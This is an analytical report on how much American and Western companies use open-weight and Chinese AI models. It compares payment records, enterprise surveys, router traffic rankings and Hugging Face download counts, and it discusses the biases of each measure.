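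Counting the businesses that pay the platforms understates the use of open-weight models. If a hospital runs Kimi through Amazon's cloud, the bill comes from Amazon, so the hospital isn't counted. The count also misses firms that host a model themselves or subscribe to a coding tool built on one. Large companies tend to buy computing from the big clouds, so these omissions could easily outweigh the overcounting. But they would have to be very large to overturn the view that closed American models still hold the market. Even if three times as many businesses used open-weight models as pay the platforms, that would be only about 10% of all businesses, less than a quarter of the number paying Anthropic.

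A more serious problem is that the few businesses on these platforms spend heavily. In June they spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median of $10.59 for all AI-spending businesses. A twentieth of the businesses could therefore account for far more than a twentieth of the AI use. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If a few hundred of those companies moved most of their work to open-weight models, a large share of spending would shift, but adoption rates would hardly change.

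Ramp's data shows little sign that businesses have moved away from closed American models. Almost all the businesses on model-serving platforms also pay Anthropic or OpenAI. In October, the two companies' most capable model lines (Opus and Fable from Anthropic, Sol and Astra from OpenAI) accounted for 69.5% of model spending, up from 67.7%. The remaining 30.5% includes spending on the same companies' cheaper models.

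Businesses buying AI for the first time aren't choosing open-weight models either. Kharazian wrote in the July update that they "most definitely are not doing that" and still go to the American model companies. This suggests that businesses add open-weight models later, once they have more experience with AI. But Kharazian warned in the same update that this is a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their growth increasingly has to come from their existing advanced spenders, who are spending more on open-weight models.

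In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable model on sale and cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after its release, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. These figures come from a separate Ramp product for tracking token spending, whose users are somewhat more technical than the main sample. Most customers who found Fable too expensive had no need to look to China, since Anthropic also sold cheaper models.

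### Paying DeepSeek directly

Direct payments to DeepSeek measure its paid use without a proxy. After R1 made headlines in January 2025, the share of American companies in Ramp's index that paid DeepSeek directly reached 0.3%, then quickly fell to 0.1%, according to The Decoder. In a sample of 50,000 companies, that would be a fall from 150 paying customers to 50.

In June 2026, two months after releasing its V4 model, DeepSeek came first on Ramp's list of trending software vendors. The list ranks companies by how fast they are growing for their size, which favours small ones. A vendor that grows from 50 customers to 200 has quadrupled, but it still serves only 0.4% of a sample of 50,000. Anthropic topped Ramp's separate list of the fastest-growing vendors that same month.

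The direct payments still matter because they mean that American companies were sending their data to DeepSeek's own servers, when many people had assumed that Western firms would use Chinese models only on American machines. Kharazian warned of the security and competitive risks and doubted that the trend would last, which was a reasonable guess after the brief surge of 2025. But DeepSeek's traffic on Vercel's gateway and on OpenRouter kept growing after June, so demand for its models has outlasted the first surge, whether or not the direct payments have.

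### Four editions of the Menlo survey

Ramp's data can show how many businesses pay a supplier but not what share of their AI work runs on open-weight models. Menlo asks companies about that share directly. Its reports run from late 2024, when Llama was the default open-weight model, to September 2026, when Chinese models had replaced it.

| Edition | Who answered | Open-weight share | Share of what |
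|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | not restated in later editions | 19% | AI workloads |
| July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at enterprises and startups | 13% | AI workloads |
| December 2025 | 495 American enterprise decision-makers | 11% | estimated spending, worked out from workloads |
| November 2026 | about 400 American enterprise decision-makers | 19% | usage, measured in tokens |
| November 2026 | same | 4% | spending |

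The July 2025 row and the 2024 figure come from Menlo Ventures (2025), and the December row comes from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). A share of workloads is very different from a share of tokens or money, so open-weight models may not have lost almost half of their share and then regained it, as the table seems to show.

An insurer might run ten AI applications, two on Llama and eight on Claude. The two on Llama process a total of 5 million tokens a month, and the eight on Claude process 95 million. Open-weight models would then account for 20% of the insurer's workloads, 5% of its tokens and, if Llama costs a fifth as much per token as Claude, about 1% of its spending.

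Menlo has also changed how it describes its market shares. In a footnote to the July 2025 edition, it says the shares reflect "the proportion of production AI usage, not spend". It asked respondents what share of their AI workloads used each model and gave more weight to larger operations. Five months later, Menlo's Tully and colleagues asked the same kind of question, compared the answers with companies' published financial results, and described the result as an estimate of dollars spent. Yet their report also describes the combined 88% share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a share of "API usage".

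The 2026 edition is the first to give separate figures for usage and spending. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in the Chinese business paper 每日经济新闻, the edition shows open-weight models rising from 11% to 19% of American enterprises' tokens between September 2025 and September 2026. Their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% over the same year. Tully and colleagues had presented the 11% as a share of dollars, from a survey in November 2025, but the new edition presents it as a share of tokens in September 2025.

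The figures for spending a year ago are also slightly inconsistent. In the December 2025 edition, the three big closed-model companies had 88% and open-weight models had 11%, for a total of 99%. The 2026 edition keeps the three companies' shares but lowers the open-weight share to 6%, which leaves another 6% unexplained. Menlo probably recalculated the open-weight figure later without revising the others.

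The figures of 19%, 13%, 11% and 19% therefore can't be read as a single trend. The first two both measure workloads, and the fall between them has a plausible cause, since Menlo Ventures reported that Llama 4 had disappointed in practice after its launch in April 2025. But the July 2025 edition had only 150 respondents. Even a simple poll of that size has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the further drop from 13% to 11% may be noise. The rise from 11% to 19% is easier to believe, because it fits Menlo's separate figures for token growth and gateways recorded much larger increases over the same period.

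Despite this uncertainty, closed models have at least four fifths of the market in every edition and by every measure. Closed-model companies were also making more money while the use of open-weight models, measured in tokens, was growing. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. By these estimates, the three companies' combined share rose from 88% to 95%.

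Closed American models also lead in coding, where open-weight models have made most of their reputation among developers. Menlo puts annual spending on AI coding tools at $34 billion. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the two companies sell with their own closed models, account for $24 billion of that, up from about $1 billion a year earlier.

Companies may have spent more on open-weight models even though these models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Menlo estimates that enterprise spending on AI deployment as a whole grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If spending on models grew at the same rate, spending on open-weight models more than tripled.

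### How much of the money goes on Chinese models

The polling company Morning Consult carried out the 2026 survey for Menlo from 8 to 26 September. The respondents were American business decision-makers with a combined AI budget of more than $4 billion, as 观察者网 reported, or about $10 million each on average. Because these are large buyers, the survey provides little evidence about very small startups or the many developers who choose their own models at weekends.

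Chinese models took 89% of these companies' spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Z.ai's GLM with 11% and Alibaba's Qwen with 3%. (The four add up to 90% because of rounding.) Llama had 7%, the highest share of any Western open-weight model.

Open-weight models account for about 4% of all model spending, and Chinese open-weight models account for 89% of that, or about 3.6% of the total. Because the 4% is rounded, the Chinese share could be anywhere from 3.1% to 4.0%. Anthropic's share is 55%, about fifteen times as large.

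| Models | Share of open-weight spending | Share of all model spending |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 61% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 0.6% |
| GLM | 11% | 0.4% |
| Llama | 7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen | 3% | 0.1% |

Kimi holds 61% of open-weight spending but less than 3% of all the money American enterprises spend on models. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reported the 61% as a share of the "overall market", which may have misled some readers of the Chinese press.

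Kimi leads in spending, while cheap DeepSeek models get the most traffic on OpenRouter. This must be partly because Kimi costs more, so each token adds more to its share of spending. But large companies may also want different things from an open-weight model. A company that already has contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI has less reason to add a weak model just because it is cheap.

The Chinese share is small but new. In late 2025 Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models made up only 1% of enterprises' API usage and about a tenth of their open-weight usage, and that Llama was still the most widely adopted open-weight model. Less than a year later, Chinese models accounted for nine tenths of open-weight spending. Enterprises had been wary of Chinese models, but those willing to use open weights soon overcame that wariness. If Chinese models' share of open-weight tokens is similar to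 their share of open-weight spending, they now process about 17% of American enterprises' tokens and are marginal only in terms of spending.

### Menlo's interests and the limits of its estimate

Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives it a large interest in the success of closed American models. Its website congratulates Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners at Menlo Ventures". Menlo also backed OpenRouter, where Chinese models lead, so it has some interest in their success too. But a report in which Anthropic has 55% of the market is good publicity for Menlo's best-known investment.

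That is not a good reason to dismiss the findings. Menlo published the 89% figure, which Chinese state media and technology sites readily repeated. It also described the growth of open-weight models as a sign of more to come. Payment records from Ramp, a company in a different business, also show Anthropic first and open-weight suppliers far behind.

Menlo's method is a bigger worry than its motive. Menlo estimates spending rather than adding up invoices, and in 2025, at least, it based the estimate on what executives said about their workloads. An executive may not know that an application the company bought runs on Qwen, or that one team has moved its document processing to DeepSeek. Tully and colleagues also left "inference and model serving" out of their estimate of the total market. Their examples of this category were AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Fireworks, which Americans pay to run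 open-weight models.

It isn't clear how much this exclusion matters. The market shares came from reported workloads, so a company that said it ran a tenth of its work on Llama would still have counted, whoever hosted the model. But the published financial results that Menlo used as a check would have been much fuller for closed models, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are widely reported and nobody publishes what Amazon earns from Kimi. Any resulting error would make open-weight spending look too low. Even if the true share were twice as high, at 8%, closed models would still take 92% of spending.

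### Why large companies prefer closed models

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures gave three reasons why adoption of open-weight models had stagnated. Their performance trailed the best closed models by nine to twelve months, they were technically harder to deploy, and enterprises were reluctant to use Chinese companies' APIs. One respondent had used Llama and DeepSeek in early trials but now ran all production work on closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up".

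The lag of nine to twelve months is longer than Raschka's benchmark-based figures suggest. Companies may have been judging the models on qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability over a long task, or on their experience with older models they had tried and abandoned. The reluctance to use Chinese APIs matters less than it did, since an American company can now get most of the same models from an American host.

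The survey also found that customers tended to stay with their suppliers. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same company, 23% hadn't changed models, and 11% had switched to another supplier. Menlo concluded that buyers choose on performance and will pay for it. The slow uptake of Fable 5 a year later suggests a limit to this willingness, but the loyalty to suppliers is harder to dismiss. Most of the companies surveyed had built their products around a particular supplier and upgraded when it released a new model. Users of Vercel's gateway, which attracts people who want to switch, behave in almost the opposite way.

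Executives at much larger companies gave a16z similar reasons. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Every company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half had over 10,000 employees. The companies operate in the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union, Asia and Australia. This is one of the few sources to look beyond America, but it doesn't break down the answers by country. An outside firm picked the executives from its own database, not at random, and all of their companies were already using AI.

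Preference for closed models had risen steadily since the first of these surveys in March 2024, and just over a third of companies now preferred them. Almost two thirds either preferred open models or had no strong preference, so preference alone can't explain why nearly all the money goes to closed models.

The executives explained that closed models were improving quickly and that their companies had few people who could run and adapt a model themselves. They also cited data security, which surprised Wang and colleagues. Supporters of open-weight models usually claim security as an advantage of self-hosting, but a company without the staff to secure its own system may feel safer with a contract that makes a supplier responsible. About 80% of the companies were comfortable using models hosted directly by the AI companies, up from about 40% in March 2024.

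Open models had less of a cost advantage than their token prices suggest. The executives compared the total cost of ownership, which includes hardware, engineers and maintenance as well as tokens. On that basis they saw the costs of open and closed models converging, and where closed models still cost more, they thought the better performance was worth it. When an established software supplier offered an AI product, 65% of companies preferred it to a newcomer's because they trusted the supplier, the product worked with their existing systems, and it was simpler to buy. This preference helps Microsoft far more than DeepSeek or a small company that hosts DeepSeek's models.

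Like Menlo, a16z has money at stake. It is an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI came first in its survey, with about 56% of the companies' spending on models. Less than two months earlier, Menlo, an Anthropic investor, had put Anthropic first, with 40% to OpenAI's 27%. It is awkward for both firms that each ranked its own investment first, though their samples differ. a16z left out AI coding startups, which are among Anthropic's heaviest customers, and surveyed only very large companies. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. The two surveys are a poor guide to which closed-model company leads, but both investors found that closed American models took most of the money, even though they had backed rival companies.

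The a16z answers date from January 2026 or earlier, before most of the models that now lead on the gateways existed. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have since weakened the argument that closed models are better, at least for ordinary coding, and American hosts can do much of the work of running a model for a company. Large companies' security reviews, supplier contracts and shortage of specialists are likely to change more slowly.

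## The view that much of the use goes uncounted

The legal publisher Thomson Reuters sells lawyers an AI assistant called CoCounsel. In August 2026, Fortune reported, the company said its own model, Thomson-1, would take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1 from Alibaba's Qwen. A law firm that subscribes to CoCounsel still pays Thomson Reuters, so its payment records don't reflect the change. The firm's documents also don't need to pass through a router. If a pollster asked the firm's partners which AI models they used, few would think of Qwen.

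People who hold this view believe that such cases are common and that even more use goes uncounted because companies host models themselves. Closed models can also go unnoticed inside finished products, but customers can't run them on private servers without the maker's permission. When a company moves work from Claude to its own copy of Qwen, its payments to Anthropic for that work stop, and the only new record may be a larger server bill. On this view, OpenRouter's rankings and Ramp's payment data can both be accurate and still miss much of what developers do with open-weight models.

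### Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Airbnb

The name of Thomson-1's base model came out gradually. On 31 July two executives published the first test results and mentioned only an unnamed open-source foundation model, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). The launch announcement on 24 August didn't name it either. The chief technology officer, Joel Hron, then told Business Insider that it was Qwen, as The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* recounts. *Thomson*, the company's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, names Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, as the base of the large version and Qwen3.6-35B as the base of a small one. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* also names Qwen. A customer who read only the launch announcement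 wouldn't have learned that Thomson-1 was built on Qwen, though Thomson Reuters wasn't keeping it secret.

The engineers first worked with Imperial to change how Qwen handles political and ethical questions, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon. They also trained the model on material from Thomson Reuters's legal, tax and news databases. On the company's own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for Qwen to 78.5 for Thomson-1, just below the 79.5 of Claude Opus 4.8. The political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, while the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, which matters little in a tool for reading contracts.

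Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and the whole project, including salaries and earlier experiments, at about $40 million. Judged by the final run alone, many companies could do the same thing, but the total is a better guide to what a first attempt costs. Most companies would need a very large Claude bill to justify spending that much.

Thomson-1 was also used narrowly at launch, starting with Tabular Analysis, the part of CoCounsel that pulls structured information out of large numbers of documents. CoCounsel as a whole still relied mostly on Claude, Hron said, and Thomson Reuters describes it as "multi-model by design". The company plans to extend Thomson-1 across its legal and tax products within a year.

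Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, named its base model from the start. Its *Tenet Research Preview* introduces Tenet as a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that Harvey post-trained with Fireworks. The two companies gave K3 about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a set of client documents, and an older Kimi model graded the results against experts' checklists. The training rewarded good work and discouraged wasted tokens. Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as K3 on Harvey's own benchmark.

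Harvey previously built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI is one of its investors. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* says that Harvey designed Tenet to displace OpenAI's models and has put Chinese weights "underneath privileged client work". But Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and says it is still expanding its computing capacity to bring the work into production. When Harvey announced Tenet, there was no sign that it had replaced anything. Another experiment may reach customers sooner. Harvey trained Z.ai's GLM-5.2 inside the production version of its document-extraction tool and got better answers than from the strongest rival models, at about a tenth of the cost.

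Airbnb's use of Qwen is older and was already in production when outsiders learned of it. *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025) reports on an October 2025 interview with Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, about why the company hadn't connected its app to ChatGPT. Chesky also described Airbnb's customer service agent, which used 13 models. He said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap, and seldom used OpenAI's latest models in production.

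What Qwen replaced at Airbnb is less clear. Chesky's comparison suggests that Qwen does work OpenAI's models could have done, but doesn't show that they ever did it. The agent did replace some human labour. By October 2025 it had reduced the number of users who needed a live representative by 15%, and by May 2026 it could handle 70% of customer service tickets, though Qwen's part in that could be large or small. The May figure comes from Lung's *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*, in which Chesky also said that Airbnb wasn't a customer of any Chinese company, sent them no data and used American open models too. If so, Airbnb's use of Qwen would be missing from any record of payments to Alibaba.

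Other cases have come to light just as haphazardly. DoorDash's chief technology officer mentioned in a social media post that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released its Composer 2 model before disclosing that it was built on Kimi, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported. The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling. Usage statistics will correctly count a developer who picks Inkling as using an American model, but they won't show Kimi's part in making it.

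Companies also have reasons not to disclose their use of Chinese models. After Chesky's remark, two U.S. House committees opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, and in July 2026 they extended it to DoorDash. Other executives may therefore avoid mentioning Qwen in interviews, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total. But they are also the most newsworthy, and in two of the three main cases the Chinese model did less than the headlines implied.

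### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

The most striking number cited for this view, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models, covers only start-ups that pitched to the venture capital firm a16z and used open-weight models. It comes from a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, that appeared in The Economist in August 2025. A later correction added the restriction to users of open-weight models. Only 20% to 30% of applicants used such models, so 16% to 24% of all applicants used Chinese ones.

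The uncorrected figure kept spreading. In November 2025, VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* presented it as a "startling reality" about the companies pitching to a16z. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, written near the end of 2025, attributes the estimate to partners at a16z in its text, but its headline applies the number to AI start-ups in general.

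a16z's own writers have used a version close to the corrected one. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, say that among developers who build with open-source tools, 80% use Chinese ones. That restores the condition but leaves out how few applicants met it, and it turns start-ups seeking money from one investor into developers at large. The same article also makes the familiar mistake of presenting the 30% peak on OpenRouter as a share of "all AI usage".

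Even the corrected figure is one investor's estimate, and it counts a start-up that uses Qwen for a single feature and Claude for everything else. But 16% to 24% is much higher than the share in Ramp's payment records, where only about 3.4% of all the businesses sampled paid a model-serving platform in July 2026, almost a year later. Much of the difference must come from the kind of company, since start-ups that pitch to a16z are unusually keen on AI. Some of it could also be use that Ramp's proxy doesn't capture.

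The estimate also suggests that start-ups moved to Chinese models before large companies did. Menlo's survey in late 2025 found Chinese models made up only about a tenth of enterprises' open-weight usage, while four in five of a16z's applicants using open-weight models were already using Chinese ones. Enterprises have since caught up in their choice of open-weight model, and the share of start-ups using Chinese models may have risen well above 24%.

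### Downloads and derived models

A company that wants to run a model on its own servers has to download the weights first, so download counts should reveal some of the use that payment records miss. Several research groups have compared countries using Hugging Face's counts and reached very different results.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
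| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Models of all kinds, including image and speech, that were less than a year old | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Past year | Downloads on the site | 41% | not given |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models from the main developers | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |

The first row is the source of a widely quoted finding that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old software often keeps fetching such models automatically without using them.

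Neither country came close to a majority on this measure. Models published by unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% of downloads, and those published by international or online groups accounted for another 23.8%. Many of these publishers repackage other people's models. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads, nearly as much as all the publishers the study classed as Chinese. If someone downloads its copy of a DeepSeek model, the download counts towards an online community and not towards China. Because more than half of the downloads have no country attached, a lead of 1.3 percentage points is very weak evidence of which country's models are downloaded more.

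*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking only original models from known developers. That explains most of the jump from 17% to 56%, though Chinese models also became more popular between the two studies. According to the report, China's total passed America's in the summer of 2025. The 41% comes from Hugging Face (2026), and Xinhua reported the same figure in July. All three percentages are worldwide, so none is specific to Western developers.

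Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. The figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, which Fortune (2026) also reported, is much higher than Lambert and Brand's data suggest. They counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, a pace that would give about 920 million in six months. Qwen may have grown very quickly, but the larger figure may also include models that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search.

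Derived models, which people adapt from a base model and upload, are somewhat better evidence of serious use than downloads because they take more effort. Lambert and Brand, who exclude copies that are merely compressed, found that Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new derived models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Constellation Research reports that by the summer of 2026 Hugging Face listed 151,448 derived models for Qwen, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models, and 82,506 for Google's. People were adding 180 to 210 new Qwen versions a day. Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000 derived models, about twice Hugging Face's number. It may be counting models on other sites or including copies that Hugging Face leaves out.

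Counts of public derived models often miss the ones that matter most to this view. Thomson Reuters published the small version of its model for academic and non-commercial use and kept the large one for its own products. A count would include the small version but miss the one that customers pay for. Counts also commonly give too much weight to little-used models, since a student's weekend project adds as much to the total as a model that a bank uses every day.

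### What a download is

Hugging Face often counts a download when nobody has downloaded the model. It counts requests for a small set of each model's files, usually a settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every such request counts, including HEAD requests, which fetch information about a file but not its contents. A program that checks daily whether a model has changed could therefore add 365 downloads a year without fetching the weights again.

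Automated builds add many more downloads. Software teams test their code each time they change it, often on a fresh virtual machine that has to download any language model the test needs. A team that runs 200 tests a day could record 6,000 downloads in a month for a model that no real user is using. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Developers prefer small models for such tests because they load quickly, so the tests especially inflate the download counts of families with many small models, such as Qwen.

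Hugging Face says in its documentation that it doesn't deduplicate downloads by user, so its public figures include repeat downloads. Longpre and colleagues could remove repeats only because they had access to internal data, and even their method would count a testing system that fetches a model once a day as up to 365 downloads a year.

Compressed copies can also inflate download counts. To run a large model on an ordinary computer, people store its weights with less precision, often in a file format called GGUF. One page may offer the same model at several levels of compression, each in its own file. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so someone who downloads all eight versions on a page adds eight downloads but probably uses only one. Hugging Face says most people download a single file, so this probably distorts the counts less than automated tests do.

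All this inflates the download counts, but a single download can also lead to an enormous amount of use. If a company downloads Qwen once and copies it over its own network to 100 servers, each answering 10,000 requests a day, it serves a million requests a day, but Hugging Face's count rises by only one. Lambert and Brand warn that this happens with large private deployments, and that cloud providers and software companies also keep their own copies. They still think the download figures get the broad trends right, because the other usage data they examined show the same trends. One of those sources is OpenRouter, though, which has an unusual set of users.

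The size of the downloaded models is more informative than the download totals. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Longpre and colleagues, who include other kinds of model, found that the median download in 2025 had 406 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the model underlying Thomson-1. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-written digest of the site's summer figures, says that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by downloads. Most downloads aren't hidden competition for Claude, because tiny models can sort emails or search documents but can't do the coding and agent work that companies buy from Anthropic.

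Among large models, China's lead is also less clear. Lambert and Brand compared each model's early downloads with the typical number for its size. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the typical number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. These results predate Kimi K3 and the summer's other Chinese models, but they suggest that companies running large models privately may use American ones more often than OpenRouter's rankings indicate.

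### How large the uncounted part could be

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many tokens Western companies process on their own servers. The closest evidence is a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. Mozilla reports that 51% had put an open model into production and 63% a closed one. This suggests that open-weight models are much more common than Ramp's count of businesses on model-serving platforms implies. But the survey covers developers worldwide, including in China, and counts models that companies rent from a host as well as those they run themselves. In Mozilla's full report, the obstacle developers named most often was the cost of computing infrastructure, at 27%, which would affect them most directly if they hosted models themselves.

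Router rankings miss all self-hosted use and most use on model-serving platforms. Fireworks alone was handling more tokens in August than OpenRouter was in November. Total open-weight use must therefore be several times what OpenRouter shows. But total closed-model use is also far larger than OpenRouter shows, so the undercount is of little help in estimating the split between them.

Menlo's survey result is harder to overturn, because Menlo asked executives about their companies' workloads, and they could include models on private servers if they knew about them. Menlo put the open-weight share of American enterprises' tokens at 19%, which leaves 81 of every 100 tokens on closed models. If executives had overlooked as much open-weight use as they reported, the share would be 38 tokens out of 119, or about 32%. For the share to reach half, they would have to have overlooked 62 tokens, more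 than three times the 19 they reported.

Those sums also count all the hidden use as open-weight, which is too high a share, because buyers may not notice closed models either. CoCounsel's customers, for example, may not realise that most of its answers come from Claude. If the finished products that companies buy get 19% of their tokens from open-weight models, the same as everything else, counting those products would not change the overall share. It would rise only by counting self-hosted models, or products that use open-weight models more than their buyers do.

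It is plausible that hidden use among American enterprises is as large as the known use, which would make 19% a serious underestimate. Hidden use three times as large as the known use is hard to believe, because executives in a16z's survey said they had few people who could run and adapt a model themselves, and the projects at Thomson Reuters and Harvey took specialist teams. Hidden use could be larger among start-ups, which often have the skills and the need to save money, and which enterprise surveys don't cover. Even a large amount of self-hosting would barely change Menlo's 4% figure for spending, because companies that self-host pay for hardware, which they buy or rent from other firms.

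Better evidence could come from asking companies directly, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China did when they wrote to Airbnb in April 2026. They asked for the name and version of each Chinese model, what Airbnb uses it for, whether Airbnb hosts it, reaches it through an API or rents it from a third party, and how much customer data it has processed each month. Asking a random sample of a few hundred companies the same questions, and extending them to American and closed models, would settle most of this dispute. The committees have instead written to three companies already known for using Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes productive discussions with the first two but gives no figures.

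Hugging Face could also improve the download counts. It already sells publishers anonymised logs of individual requests for their own models, which publishers can use to separate HEAD requests from real downloads and to help count unique downloaders. If Alibaba, Google and Meta all published such figures for models above, say, 100 billion parameters, outsiders could see how many separate users download the models that compete with Claude, though not how much those users run them.

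Contracts may eventually provide some of the missing numbers. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Next Web. In August, Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking up to 30% of what their clouds earn from K3. Unresolved questions included how to audit token usage. Such a deal would give Moonshot a regular count of K3's tokens on the largest American clouds, but it wouldn't cover companies that download the weights and run them privately for their own staff.

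## Whether router rankings represent Western developers

The argument that developers have already switched holds only if router customers behave as Western developers in general do now, or will in a few months. OpenRouter doesn't claim this, and the notes under its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) describe the figures as traffic through OpenRouter, "not the whole market". The rankings leave out most AI use, and the use they include comes from unusual customers in many countries, some of whom pay nothing.

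### How much traffic the rankings miss

OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through its own service. This leaves out model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers, and consumer apps and websites (刘, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*). Before adding up the tokens, OpenRouter also removes any request that a customer or app has chosen to keep private. A law firm is more likely to choose that setting than someone writing fan fiction, so the rankings may underrepresent privacy-conscious businesses even among OpenRouter's own customers.

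A rough comparison with Menlo's survey suggests that OpenRouter's rankings miss most enterprise use. OpenRouter handles 210 trillion tokens a week, or about 900 trillion a month. Menlo estimates that enterprises use about 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month, according to 观察者网. If that is 19% of all their tokens, they use about 15,000 trillion in total, and OpenRouter's traffic equals about 6% of that.

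The two figures cover different populations, since OpenRouter serves hobbyists and startups worldwide and Menlo surveyed American enterprises. Menlo's token estimate may also cover more than the United States. At the average prices in the same report, $0.13 per million open-weight tokens and $0.70 per million closed ones, 15,000 trillion tokens a month would cost about $108 billion a year. By 岳's account, Menlo estimates that enterprises worldwide spend $177 billion a year on AI, including $77 billion on finished applications. The remaining $100 billion is close to that cost, which suggests that the token estimate is worldwide too. In that case, American enterprises use fewer than 15,000 trillion tokens a month, and OpenRouter is larger by comparison but still handles a small part of the total.

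In late 2025, OpenAI's API processed more than eight times as many tokens as OpenRouter, whose traffic has since grown 29-fold. If use of OpenAI's API grew about twelvefold, as Menlo estimates that enterprises' use of closed models did in the year to September, it would now process about 100 trillion tokens a day, compared with OpenRouter's 30 trillion. This is only a guess, but it suggests that one closed-model company's API still handles about three times OpenRouter's traffic.

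The missing traffic includes both closed and open-weight models, though not necessarily in the same proportions as on OpenRouter. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analysed a year of OpenRouter's public data and found that OpenAI was not the most used model developer in any month. It suggests this is probably because most of OpenAI's customers go to OpenAI directly. OpenAI's rank on OpenRouter, which was below Xiaomi's in some weeks, is poor evidence of how much Western developers use GPT models.

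Router rankings can also undercount small open-weight models. In a study of 100 trillion tokens, Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing their share of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter, and suggested that the era of small models might be over. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that many small models run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips, where no router can count them. Developers have little reason to pay OpenRouter for a model that runs on their own laptop. Small models also made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted.

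### Who uses a router

A developer who wants only Claude can open an account with Anthropic and avoid OpenRouter's fee of about 5%. A router is more useful to someone who wants to compare prices, switch models often, or use models from companies they have never dealt with. These people are also the most likely to try a new Chinese model.

Router rankings leave out tokens that developers buy directly from AI companies, which can greatly distort the figures. Suppose 1,000 developers each use the same number of tokens. Of these, 900 use only Claude and buy it from Anthropic, while the other 100 use a router and send 60% of their tokens to Chinese models. The router's ranking would give Chinese models a 60% share, but their share among all 1,000 developers would be 6%. The ranking would also show 60% if all 1,000 developers sent 60% of their tokens to Chinese models.

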